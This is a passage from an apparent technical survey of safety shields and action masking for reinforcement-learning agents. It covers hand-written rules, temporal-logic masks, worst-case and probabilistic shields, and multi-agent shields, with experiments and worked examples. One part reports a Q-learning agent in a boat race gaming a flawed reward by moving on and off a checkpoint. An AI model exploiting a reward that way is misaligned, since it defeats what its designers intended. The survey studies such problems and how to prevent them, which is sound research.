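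The conclusion does hold if the agent has a safe way to continue and every reward other than the one for failure is zero or positive. All three games in the 2024 experiments meet this condition, so the gap in the argument doesn't affect their results. It matters in games that give a negative reward for every step, as many grid worlds do. Even there, the union keeps the unsafe action out. The agent in the altered grid world would have to take the route to the goal and receive −3.5, which its designer would presumably welcome. But the method no longer guarantees that keeping the agent safe won't reduce its reward.

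### The rules for CartPole, lane keeping and Flappy Bird

In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step, up to a limit of 200 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole leans by 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. The lane-keeping task uses TORCS, a racing simulator, in which the agent steers a car for about 5,000 steps, or two laps. The reward is 0 while the car stays on the road and −200 if it leaves. In Flappy Bird, the agent chooses at each step whether to flap, and must guide a bird through gaps between pipes. It earns 1 for each pair of pipes it clears, 0.1 for every other step it survives, and −1 for a crash.

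| Game | When the rule applies | Blocked action | Backup action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | The pole leans more than 3° and is still tipping | Pushing the cart away from the side the pole is tipping towards | The other push |
| Lane keeping | The car is more than halfway from the centre to the edge | Steering towards that edge | The same amount of steering in the opposite direction |
| Flappy Bird | The bird is below the gap | Not flapping | Flapping |
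| Flappy Bird | The bird is above the gap | Flapping | Not flapping |

The CartPole row follows the paper's description in words rather than its formula, which appears to swap the two pushes. The formula forbids pushing left when the angle is negative and decreasing. In the standard version of the game, a negative angle means the pole is leaning left, and pushing left brings the cart back under it.

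Most actions in this table don't end the episode, so they fall outside the assumption about unsafe actions. A wrong push at 3 degrees leaves the pole far from the 12-degree limit, and the agent can often still recover, although Politowicz and colleagues argue that making the lean worse invariably leads to failure. Likewise, a bird that is above the gap and far from the next pipes can flap once more and still come down in time. By the strict definition, both actions are permissible, because the agent could still achieve the best return after taking them. The rules meet only the looser standard of being good advice about how to play.

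CartPole and Flappy Bird also have only two actions, so blocking one amounts to choosing the other. In Flappy Bird, the rule determines every move when the bird is above or below the gap, and the agent has a free choice only when the bird is level with it. The shield also uses the exact positions of the bird and the pipes, while the agent has to learn from pixels. Some of the improvement over an unshielded agent must come from this extra information, but the published comparison doesn't include a random agent with the same shield, which would have shown how much.

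When steering is continuous, the designer has more choice about the backup action. The lane-keeping shield turns a hard left into an equally hard right. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) describes a gentler alternative, where a constraint solver searches for the permitted action closest to the one the agent chose. Under the lane-keeping rule, which forbids only steering towards the near edge, that action would be driving straight ahead. Spieker also suggests changing what the agent observes, for instance by hiding an item from its inventory while the item is dangerous to use. Constraints of this general kind made PPO agents more reliable and quicker to train in a card game with strict rules and a grid world with a puzzle.

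De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen give the policy upper and lower limits on its action that vary with the state, so no action needs replacing. In the lane-keeping example, the policy could steer only straight ahead or to the right whenever the car was too far to the left. They applied such limits to two benchmark problems and a more complicated driving task.

### How fast the agents learned

Politowicz and colleagues compared their shield with an unshielded baseline and two other shields. In CartPole and Flappy Bird, the baseline was double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate values. In the car task, where steering is continuous, the baseline was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which one network outputs an action and another estimates its value. One of the other shields computes its safe states before training by solving a game against a worst-case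 opponent. The second simulates the future with a model that the designer supplies. The team ran each method five times with different random seeds.

| Game | Unshielded baseline | Hand-written rules | Precomputed shield | Look-ahead shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Not solved after 500 episodes | Solved in 200 episodes | Ahead at first, then overtaken | Slower, with a worse final policy |
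| Lane keeping | Struggled to find a solution | Solved in 40 episodes | Competitive, with a lower peak | Far behind |
| Flappy Bird | 1,750 episodes to reach a score of 200 | 1,550 episodes | Failed | Fastest at first, then levelled off below both |

The hand-written rules made a large difference in CartPole and lane keeping. Runs in these games also varied less around the best score, which suggests the rules made learning more dependable as well as faster. However, the training settings came from earlier work and were not tuned, so a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

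Lane keeping is a special case because of its reward. As published, an episode scores 0 if the car stays on the road for both laps and −200 if it leaves at any point. An unshielded agent gets no credit for staying on the road longer than before, and a steering rule can help a lot in this kind of problem.

In Flappy Bird, training was shorter by 200 episodes out of 1,750, or about 11 percent. Politowicz and colleagues report that this amounted to more than 20 hours of computing, probably because episodes get long once the bird has learned to survive. This result is weaker evidence than the other two because there were only five runs per method and no statistical test. The look-ahead shield learned this game faster than any other method, but its final performance was worse than even the unshielded agent's. A designer with limited training time might reasonably have preferred it. Politowicz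 and colleagues attribute the weak final performance to the shield's model, which did not flag some unsafe situations, so the result reflects that particular model as much as looking ahead in general.

The comparison with the precomputed shield has other problems. Politowicz and colleagues credited the reward to the executed action in their own method, but to the agent's original proposal when they tested the precomputed shield. Alshiekh and colleagues, who developed the precomputed shield, always update the executed action. The precomputed shield was therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to how its permitted set was obtained. In lane keeping, the agent using it also had to choose between five fixed steering actions, while the other agents steered freely. The car often drifted very close to the right-hand edge, and Politowicz and colleagues suspect that the agent was relying on the shield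 instead of learning to drive.

### Where the protection runs out

Politowicz and colleagues write that their shield guarantees correct behaviour by definition, since it blocks every action in the unsafe set. This is true only if the set is complete. They deliberately left it incomplete to save the designer work, reasoning that the agent can generalise from the unsafe actions it experiences to similar ones elsewhere. But the agent has to experience a failure before it can generalise from it, and shields are meant to prevent such failures.

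They also concede that the shield protects the agent for only one step. If the car is already moving too fast towards the edge, blocking a further turn in that direction won't save it. In a simplified example, the car's position runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at the left-hand edge, and at each step the agent can change the car's sideways speed by 0.05 before it moves.

Suppose the car reaches position 0.5 while drifting left at 0.3 per step. The shield blocks left turns from here on, and the agent steers right as hard as it can. The drift slows to 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 over the next three steps, and the car moves to 0.75, 0.95 and 1.10. The last position is off the road, even though the agent never took a blocked action. To stay on the road at that initial speed, the agent would have had to start steering back before position 0.25.

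The same rule is too strict for a slower car. At position 0.51, with a drift of 0.1, the shield would also block a left turn, even though the car would get no farther than 0.81 if the agent made that turn and then steered right as hard as possible. The correct threshold depends on speed as well as position. To account for speed, a designer has to work out the stopping distance at every speed, and writing the rule by hand is then no longer quick, which was its appeal.

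The Flappy Bird rule has a similar flaw. It ignores the bird's vertical speed and applies only once the bird is above or below the gap. When the bird is between the pipes and just under the upper one, it is still inside the gap, so the rule allows the agent to flap and hit the pipe. *Faster and Safer Training by Embedding High-Level Knowledge into Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has two hand-written rules for this situation, which apply when the bird is between the pipes and its distance from one of them is smaller than the bird. These rules also made a DQN learn faster. The two sets of rules could be combined, but neither paper gives designers a way to know when the list is complete.

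There is little evidence that the 2024 shield kept the agents safe. For each method, Politowicz and colleagues took the best policy and plotted a single test episode, marking the moments when the agent took an unsafe action. The plot for their own shield showed none, which was almost guaranteed because the shield removes the actions the plot would mark. The plots confirm that the software worked, but they don't show whether agents crashed less often during training, and the paper gives no crash counts for any method. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list learning from few interactions and minimizing violations as challenges that agents face in the real world. The 2024 results provide evidence mainly about the first.

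The learning curves also show little about long-run stability. Politowicz and colleagues ended each curve at its peak, reasoning that many users only want to extract the best policy and don't care if training goes wrong afterwards. That is reasonable for someone who saves the best policy and stops training. But a collapse after the peak would matter for an agent that keeps learning while in use, and these curves could not show one.

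### Rules that depend on the past

All the rules so far depend only on the present state. Some safety rules also depend on what happened earlier, such as one that forbids a robot to serve the same guest twice. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer write a logical formula for each action that refers to earlier steps. The action is permitted only while its formula is true.

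The formulas use *and*, *or* and *not*, together with two operators for time. "Yesterday $\varphi$" means that $\varphi$ was true at the previous step. "$\varphi_1$ since $\varphi_2$", written $\varphi_1\,S\,\varphi_2$, means that $\varphi_2$ was true at some point and $\varphi_1$ has been true at every step after it. A program doesn't have to store the whole history to check this, because it can update the answer from one step to the next:

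$$(\varphi_1\,S\,\varphi_2)_t = \varphi_{2,t} \lor \big(\varphi_{1,t} \land (\varphi_1\,S\,\varphi_2)_{t-1}\big)$$

It therefore needs to store only which parts of each formula were true one step ago. The agent must also observe these values, just as it must observe the internal state of a shield that counts steps. Varricchione and colleagues proved that, with this addition, the agent can learn the best policy that the mask allows. The number of extra yes-or-no features grows in proportion to the length of the formulas, so the number of states can grow exponentially. Computing a shield from a comparable formula about the future can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

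One example is a water tank that Alshiekh and colleagues used to demonstrate shields. The tank holds 100 litres and must never be full or empty. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The mask allows "open" if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve is already open or has been closed for at least three seconds. It allows "close" if the level is at least 4 litres and the valve is already closed or has been open for at least three seconds.

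A rule worked out by hand can protect an agent for more than one step, as the limits of 93 and 4 litres do here. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can rise by at most 2 litres a second for three seconds, to 99. If it closes at 4 litres, the level can fall to 1. If the valve opened at 94 litres or closed at 3, the tank could overflow or run dry before the valve could change again. The designer has already worked this out, so the program only has to compare the level with a fixed number.

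As written, though, the formulas can leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres and a second later the level is 95. "Open" is then forbidden because the level is above 93, and "close" is forbidden because the valve has been open for only one second. Varricchione and colleagues assume that at least one action is always available, but these two formulas don't ensure it. Applying the limits on the level only when the valve is free to change fixes the problem.

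Varricchione and colleagues also proved that a mask of this kind can reproduce any shield, provided it has access to the state of the model used to build the shield. Their proof constructs the mask from an existing shield, so it shows that the formulas can express the right conditions but does not help a designer find them without computing a shield first. They recommend their method when the safety rule translates easily into conditions on individual actions, or when no model is available.

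Their experiments, unlike those of Politowicz and colleagues, include a count of violations. In the first, a robot on a 5×5 grid serves drinks and snacks to four guests, some of whom are children. It must not give alcohol to a child, or more than one drink and one snack to anyone. The robot can't tell children from adults and doesn't remember whom it has served, but the mask has both pieces of information. The comparison agent had no mask and received extra rewards for following the rules. Over ten runs of 4,000 episodes, its median number of violations was 164.5. The masked agent, which could not break the rules, learned to complete the four deliveries sooner and earned a higher median reward.

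The second experiment used a boat race with a flawed reward. The boat is supposed to sail clockwise round a track with four checkpoints. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching a checkpoint from the correct side earns 3. An agent can therefore move off a checkpoint and back on to gain 3 − 2 = 1 point without progressing round the track. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned to do this, and its performance, measured as clockwise minus anticlockwise moves, was 0 out of 100. The masked agent learned to sail proper laps.

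The mask allows the boat to go west, for example, only if the last checkpoint it passed was the eastern or the southern one. After any checkpoint, two of the four directions remain and neither leads back the way the boat came, so the designer has more or less told the agent which way to sail. The experiment shows that a mask can make up for a bad reward when the designer already knows what good behaviour looks like. This is useful, but much less than discovering the flaw in the reward. The mask also doesn't really need to remember the last checkpoint, since a one-way rule for each part of the track would have had the same effect.

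### When the rules are missing or wrong

In a text adventure, the player can type so many different commands that nobody can write a formula for each one. In 2018, Zahavy and colleagues proposed the action elimination network for such games, a second network that works alongside a DQN and learns to predict which actions to rule out in the current state. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS noted that the tests used games with over a thousand actions, and that training the network depends on an external signal about which actions to eliminate. A suitable signal might be the game's reply that a command makes no sense.

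Such a reply comes after the agent has typed the command, so it is a Type 1 judgement. The network turns it into a Type 2 prediction that the agent can use before its next attempt. This works well in a text game because a useless command wastes only a turn. In the grid world, however, the agent would have to fall into the pit to get its first example of a fatal move, unless someone supplied the labels in advance.

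Hand-written rules work from the first step, but if one of them is wrong, the agent never gets the evidence that would expose the mistake. An agent under the rule about distance in the grid world would never find out that going north leads to the goal. Veronese and colleagues (2026) apply partial rules less rigidly. These rules may come from a person or from training on easier versions of the task. Their method infers the most promising actions from the rules and uses them to guide both the exploratory and the greedy choices of an ε-greedy agent. It works even when the rules are imperfect. Recommending good actions can speed up learning, as the original permissibility functions did, but it doesn't prevent the agent from taking dangerous ones, such as walking east into the pit.

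## Shields computed against a worst-case opponent

The hand-written lane-keeping rule failed at high speed because nobody had worked out a stopping distance for every speed. A program can work out such limits from a safety rule and a model of what can happen. It finds every state from which an accident may become unavoidable and blocks the actions that could lead there. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the approach to research on safety games from 2015, and Alshiekh and colleagues adapted it for learning agents in 2017. Their shield treats everything outside the agent's control as an opponent trying to cause an accident. It ignores probabilities, so an event that happens once in a million games counts as much as one that happens in every game.

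### From a safety rule to a game

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to *and*, *or* and *not*. $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on, and $X\varphi$ means that it holds at the next step. The rule for the small grid world is

$$G\,\neg(\text{pit} \lor \text{collision})$$

The method works only for safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "The agent never enters the pit" is a safety rule. "The agent eventually reaches the goal" is not, because an agent that has wandered for a thousand steps could still get there. The shield therefore prevents the agent from breaking safety rules but doesn't ensure that it reaches its goal.

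A standard translation turns the rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states depending on what happens at each step. It enters an error state the first time the rule is broken. The automaton for the grid world needs only one other state, because its rule doesn't depend on earlier steps. A rule with a time limit, such as the one about staying on a bomb, needs extra states to count the steps.

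The designer also supplies a model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. It lists what can follow each action, without probabilities, and can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. In the grid world, it must include the positions of both pieces and the opponent's limit of one cell per move, but it can omit the rewards and the location of the goal. The model must cover every event that happens in reality, and it may include others.

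The program then combines the automaton and the model into a product game. Each state of this game pairs an automaton state with a model state, so it records the current situation and the parts of the past that the rule depends on. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks any outcome that the model allows, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

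To solve the game, the program starts from the set $U$ of unsafe states and adds the dangerous ones in rounds:

$$D_0 = U, \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap D_k \neq \emptyset \ \text{for every action } a \,\}$$

$\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ is the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. Each round adds the states in which every action gives the opponent a way into the set found so far. The program stops when a round adds nothing, and the remaining states form the winning region $W$. The permitted set in state $s$ contains every action $a$ for which $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ lies entirely inside $W$. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

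The small grid world has 60 states, and six of them are unsafe: three with the agent in the pit, one for each position of the opponent, and three with both pieces in the same cell. The first round adds no states to these six because this board has no dangerous states, so the winning region is the other 54. The shield still blocks the agent's step east from column 2 in ten of the twelve possible combinations of the agent's row and the opponent's position. It permits the step only into (3,2) when the opponent is at (3,4), and into (3,4) when the opponent is at (3,2).

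With a small change to the board, the backward pass has more to compute. Suppose that column 3 is a trench. The agent can step down into it from either side, but can climb out only at (3,2).

| Round | Agent | Opponent | Why no action is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,4) | (3,3) | Going south hits the opponent, and if the agent stays, the opponent can move north onto it |
| 2 | (3,4) | (3,2) | If the agent stays, the opponent can move to (3,3), which round 1 marked as dangerous; if the agent goes south, the opponent can step onto it |
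| 2 | (3,3) | (3,2) | Going south hits the opponent, staying lets the opponent step onto the agent, and going north lets it follow to (3,3) |
| 3 | – | – | Nothing to add |

The winning region shrinks to 51 states, and one of the two permitted crossings disappears. With the agent at (2,4) and the opponent at (3,2), the shield now blocks east. The opponent couldn't reach (3,4) on its next move, so a one-step lookahead would have allowed the move. But once in the trench, the agent couldn't be sure of getting out.

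Könighofer and colleagues apply the same procedure to a drone in a windy grid, with the wind as the opponent. The procedure marks cells from which the wind can force the drone into a building within one, two or three steps.

### Planning ahead in the water tank

The water tank, which Varricchione and colleagues protected with hand-written formulas, shows how the method handles a rule that depends on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues write the limits on the level and the three-second rule for the valve as

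$$\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \land G(\text{level} < 100) \\
& \land\; G\big((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}\big) \\
& \land\; G\big((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open}\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two more steps. Besides its error state, the automaton has six states that track whether the valve is open and how recently it changed. The model divides the water level into 100 bands of one litre. The product game therefore has 602 states, made up of 600 ordinary states (6 × 100), one for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the model excludes.

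The backward pass starts from overflow. In whole litres, the highest safe level is 99 if the valve is free to close. If it has to stay open for one more second, up to 2 litres may come in while none flows out, so the highest safe level is 97. With two more seconds it is 95, and with three it is 93. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 and, by the same reasoning, closing it when the level is below 4.

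The program derives the same limits as the hand-written formulas, so the designer doesn't have to repeat the calculation when something changes. If the valve had to stay open for five seconds, for example, the designer would change the rule and the program would lower the limit to 89.

A shield that assumes the worst case can also block actions that would turn out to be harmless. In the tank example, closing the valve at 3 litres does no harm if nobody draws water for the next few seconds, but the shield blocks this action because, in the model, the water could run out.

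A heater keeps the water warm, and the designer doesn't know how its energy use depends on the water level. The shield contains no information about heating, so the agent still has to learn by trial and error which levels use the least energy.

### What the proofs guarantee

Alshiekh and colleagues proved two properties of these shields. The first, correctness, means that the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. The agent starts in the winning region, where every state has at least one action whose possible outcomes all lie in the region. The shield permits only such actions, so the agent never leaves the region.

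Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if the opponent can force a breach within a finite number of steps after it. The proof constructs an MDP that fits the model and everything observed so far, and gives positive probability to every outcome the model allows. In this MDP, the blocked action leads to a breach with positive probability whatever the agent does later, so a shield that permitted it could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a wider class of rules. The winning region is the largest set of states from which the agent can keep the rule, so a shield that permits every move inside it restricts no more than necessary.

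Both properties are relative to the model. If the opponent in the grid world never moved down from (3,3), the shield would still block the agent from crossing below it, because the model allows that move. This would still be minimal interference as the proof defines it. A designer who knew that the opponent never moved down from there could put that into the model and get a more permissive shield.

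A model that leaves out something the environment can do is worse. In the published construction, if the environment does it, the product game moves to a state that counts as a win for the agent, and the shield permits every action from then on. If the opponent in the grid world jumped two cells even once, the shield would then let the agent walk into the pit. This is acceptable in a proof, because the shield only has to work where the model is right, but it is a poor design for a real system. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking or landing.

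### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in six games. An early version of the paper, from 2017, includes the Atari game Seaquest, which the version published in 2018 replaces with a maze in the style of Pac-Man. The researchers used a single desktop computer, and each shield for which they report a computation time took seconds at most.

| Game | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield | Result |
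|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with bombs | Q-learning | 2 s | The shielded agent learned faster than the unshielded ones |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 s | Only the unshielded agent had negative rewards |
| Driving round a block | DQN | 2 s | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training; the shielded car never crashed and learned faster |
| Seaquest | DQN | – | The shielded agent broke no rules and scored about the same |
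| 18×5 maze with a ghost | Approximate Q-learning | Under 7 s | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |
| Water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a close relative | Under 1 s | All agents found the best policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

In the 9×9 grid, Alshiekh and colleagues also gave an unshielded agent a large penalty for unsafe actions. That agent never reached the highest reward, although the unshielded agent with the ordinary penalty did. This fits the evidence from microRTS that penalties can discourage exploration.

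A shield's model can be coarse and still be useful, as in the driving task. The car moves 3 pixels per step in a 480×480-pixel area and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees per step. The shield receives only a signal for each side of the car that is less than 60 pixels from a wall, while the DQN uses the car's exact position and heading. These signals are enough because a car heading straight for a wall needs twelve steps to turn 90 degrees and gets only a little over 20 pixels closer while turning.

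In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface for air. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without any divers while it still had enough oxygen. The DQN learned from screen images, while the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator. Shielding prevented violations but didn't change performance, probably because the rules cover only a small part of what makes a good score, and the agent still has to learn to shoot and dodge.

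These experiments are weak evidence about how many accidents a shield prevents. Alshiekh and colleagues plotted rewards but did not publish counts of violations for the unshielded agents. The curves also cover only 100 to 150 episodes in every game except the water tank, which ran for 1,000.

### A hostile drone and a patrolling guard

In later experiments that counted violations, Könighofer and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to deliver packages in a grid with buildings and a second drone. They modelled the second drone as trying to collide, so the shield's guarantee holds however that drone flies. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. They trained the agent with PPO for 120,000 steps, with and without a pre-shield, and averaged the results over five runs.

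The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but it collided many times while learning. Könighofer and colleagues explain that avoiding the other drone is the hard part of this task, and because the shield handles it, the agent only has to find the way to the target.

Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test in 2026 in MiniGridSafe, their set of grid worlds. The agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a guard, and the rewards are the same as in the small grid world. They again used PPO and averaged five runs. This time, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the guard and its reward stayed low throughout training, while the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal.

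The guard follows a fixed route, but the software that generates the model treats any other moving figure as hostile, so the shield was stricter than necessary. The agent still learned quickly, which suggests that some excess caution does little harm when the board leaves enough room to go around. The two demonstrations, together with Seaquest and the game Evade in the experiments by Carr and colleagues, suggest that a shield speeds up learning most when staying safe is the hardest part of the game.

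### When the worst case is too strict

A worst-case shield can be so cautious that the agent can't complete its task. Suppose the opponent in the small grid world could jump to any of its three cells in one move. Every step into column 3 would then risk a collision, so the shield would block them all. The agent would stay safe on the western side of the board but never reach the goal. The winning region would still contain 54 states, so its size is a poor indicator of whether the agent can complete the task.

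A shield against a worst-case opponent does not always exist. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of sensors that occasionally fail. A model that leaves out these failures is too optimistic, but if the opponent can make the sensors fail at every step, there may be no action that is safe in every case, and therefore no shield. They concede that a worst-case view may be overly conservative because it does not distinguish likely events from improbable ones.

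One reply is that some applications need an absolute guarantee and have to accept its drawbacks. Another is to limit the modeled opponent to what the real one can do. The original grid world is playable because its model limits the opponent to one cell per move. The rules of a game or the top speed of a machine often make such a limit easy to justify, but each added assumption could turn out to be false.

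If no action meets the standard, the designer can lower it. Könighofer and colleagues call this the practical solution, and it leads to shields that tolerate a small risk. The software by Pranger and Könighofer permits the lowest-risk actions in individual states where no action meets the standard. This lets the agent continue, but the absolute guarantee no longer applies in those states.

### One shield for several learning agents

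When several agents learn at once, each is a hazard to the others. The simplest approach is to treat them as one agent and compute a shield for their joint actions, but the game grows exponentially with the number of agents. On the small board, each additional agent multiplies the number of states by 20 and the number of joint actions by 5. Seven agents would give 3.8 billion states. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states, but Pranger and Könighofer's tool stores every state individually and works only for small games.

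*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested a centralised shield of this kind. When the shield finds a joint action unsafe, it changes the actions of as few agents as possible and penalises those agents. For example, if one agent waits in a corridor and another tries to move into its cell, the shield makes the second one wait too.

A factored shield divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield. Each shield therefore has to cover only the few agents that can be in its block at once. An agent that crosses into another block moves from one shield to the next. If the next shield does not allow the move, the agent stays where it is.

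The tests used four maps in which two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The agents learned using CQ-learning, in which they act independently except where conflicts arise. The table shows results after 1,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Map | Reward without shield | Collisions without shield | Reward with centralised shield | Reward with factored shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
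| ISR | 89.5 | 0.4 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 0.2 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 0.9 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 0.3 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Neither shield allowed any collisions. With independent Q-learning, a simpler algorithm, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report 72.6 collisions on the SUNY map. The collision figures appear to be totals over ten test episodes, since the average reward on that map fits about seven collisions per episode. Raising the collision penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions with that algorithm, and on two maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets to avoid the penalty.

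The centralised shield raised the reward on three of the four maps, most clearly on the MIT map, where the agents needed 28 steps instead of 43. The factored shield did somewhat worse, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that agents lose time when they switch between shields. But they could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on these maps. With factored shields, they trained four agents for 20,000 episodes in two navigation tasks. The shielded agents had no collisions, while unshielded agents had about 207 in one task and 14,419 in the other. In the second task the unshielded agents earned more reward, since the penalty for a collision was only 1 point.

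### Shields that rely on each other

Factored shields still have to coordinate while the agents are moving. Giving each agent its own shield would avoid this, but such a shield may not exist if it must treat all the other agents as hostile. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) shows this with a line of cars, each of which must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the car in front. A car cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it, and after such a crash it comes to a standstill and can no longer keep the right distance to the car in front. It therefore has no worst-case shield.

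Their solution lets each car's shield assume that the car behind will not crash into that car. The assumption is sound because the car behind has its own shield, which guarantees this. The rear car's shield assumes nothing, the next car's shield relies on the rear car's guarantee, and so on up the line. The order matters because if all the shields relied on each other, the reasoning would be circular and prove nothing. The cars do not need to communicate on the road.

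Separate shields take far less time to compute than a centralised one. For a line of three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a centralised shield after 12 hours, with less than 3 percent done. When they cut the maximum distance from 200 to 50, the centralised shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars and the full distance, computing the shields took 6.5 seconds, since every car could use the same one.

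They then trained the nine controlled cars one at a time, from front to back, to minimise the total distance between cars during 100 seconds of driving. This method reduced the total to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving, and the shielded cars had no violations in testing. A shielded policy that chose actions for all the cars at once barely improved on random driving. The comparison without shields used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, with a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. In its best run, the cars reached a lower total of 16,854 by driving very close together and risking a crash, but the total in other runs often exceeded 100,000.

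In a second test, ten chemical production units had to keep their tanks from overflowing or running dry while buying as little material as possible. Training the shielded units one at a time gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for training them together and 291 for the best MAPPO run. The shields took less than a second to compute. MAPPO had no shield and also used a different learning algorithm, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of shielding.

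Separate shields can also rule out the team's best joint action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team earns most when the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. Shields that assume the worst about the other agent must forbid each agent from choosing 1, which rules out the best outcome. If the second agent commits to always choosing 0, the first can safely choose 1.

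Adalat and colleagues call a set of such commitments a contract. A program checks the commitments together by computing a winning region for the whole set, so they may depend on each other circularly, which the method of Brorholt and colleagues does not allow. The program builds a library of safe contracts before training. A selection algorithm then tries them out between episodes and favours those that earn the team more reward. In one of the six test games, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. Without a contract, the runner has to stay out of the doorways because the others might step off the plates.

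In three of the games, including this one, no set of separate worst-case shields could satisfy the full safety rule. Where such shields existed, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using the shields, and their results approached those of a shielded central controller. The method can find the best safe joint behavior only if the library contains a contract that allows it, and the program searches only short formulas. Brorholt and colleagues had to write their guarantees by hand, and they describe finding them as an art.

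## Shields that allow a bounded risk

In the grid world with a trench, a worst-case shield stops the agent from stepping into the top of column 3 while the opponent is two cells below, even though the opponent may well stay where it is. A designer who knows how likely each of the opponent's moves is can calculate the chance of a collision and permit the step if that chance is small enough.

### The risk of an action

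The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action and then acts as safely as possible. A program usually computes it over a fixed number of steps $h$, the horizon, with the action itself as the first step. Let $v_h(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$ within $h$ steps. It is always 1 if $s$ is already unsafe, and $v_0(s)$ is 0 for every other state. For those other states, the program then looks one step further in each round:

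$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{h-1}(s'), \qquad v_h(s) = \min_a \text{risk}_h(s,a)$$

With an absolute threshold $\varepsilon$, the permitted set contains every action whose risk is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\{\, a : \text{risk}_h(s,a) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the horizon is unlimited, this shield blocks the same actions as a worst-case shield.

In the trench, suppose the agent steps east to (3,4) while the opponent is at (3,2). The opponent can't reach it at once, so the risk over one step is 0. With probability one third, however, the opponent moves up to (3,3). The agent can then only wait, and the opponent steps onto it with probability one third. The risk over two steps is therefore 1/9. Continuing the calculation gives these values:

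| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stepping in | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The agent can't get past the opponent to the only exit, at (3,2), so they will eventually collide. With a threshold of 0.25, a shield that looks three steps ahead permits the move and one that looks four steps ahead blocks it. A threshold therefore means little unless the designer also states the horizon.

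Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield with an unlimited horizon can be nearly as strict as a worst-case shield, because an event with a small probability at every step will almost certainly happen eventually. They suggest matching the horizon to a practical limit, such as the length of the mission or the expected battery life. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

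An unlimited horizon also needs a more careful algorithm. The values in the table approach the true risk of 1 from below, so stopping after ten rounds would give a risk of only 0.70. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) explains that a safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the risk and lists newer versions of the algorithm that provide one.

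### Absolute and relative thresholds

If the risk of every action in a state exceeds the threshold, a shield can fall back on the lowest-risk actions. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead permits any action whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoid the problem by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if

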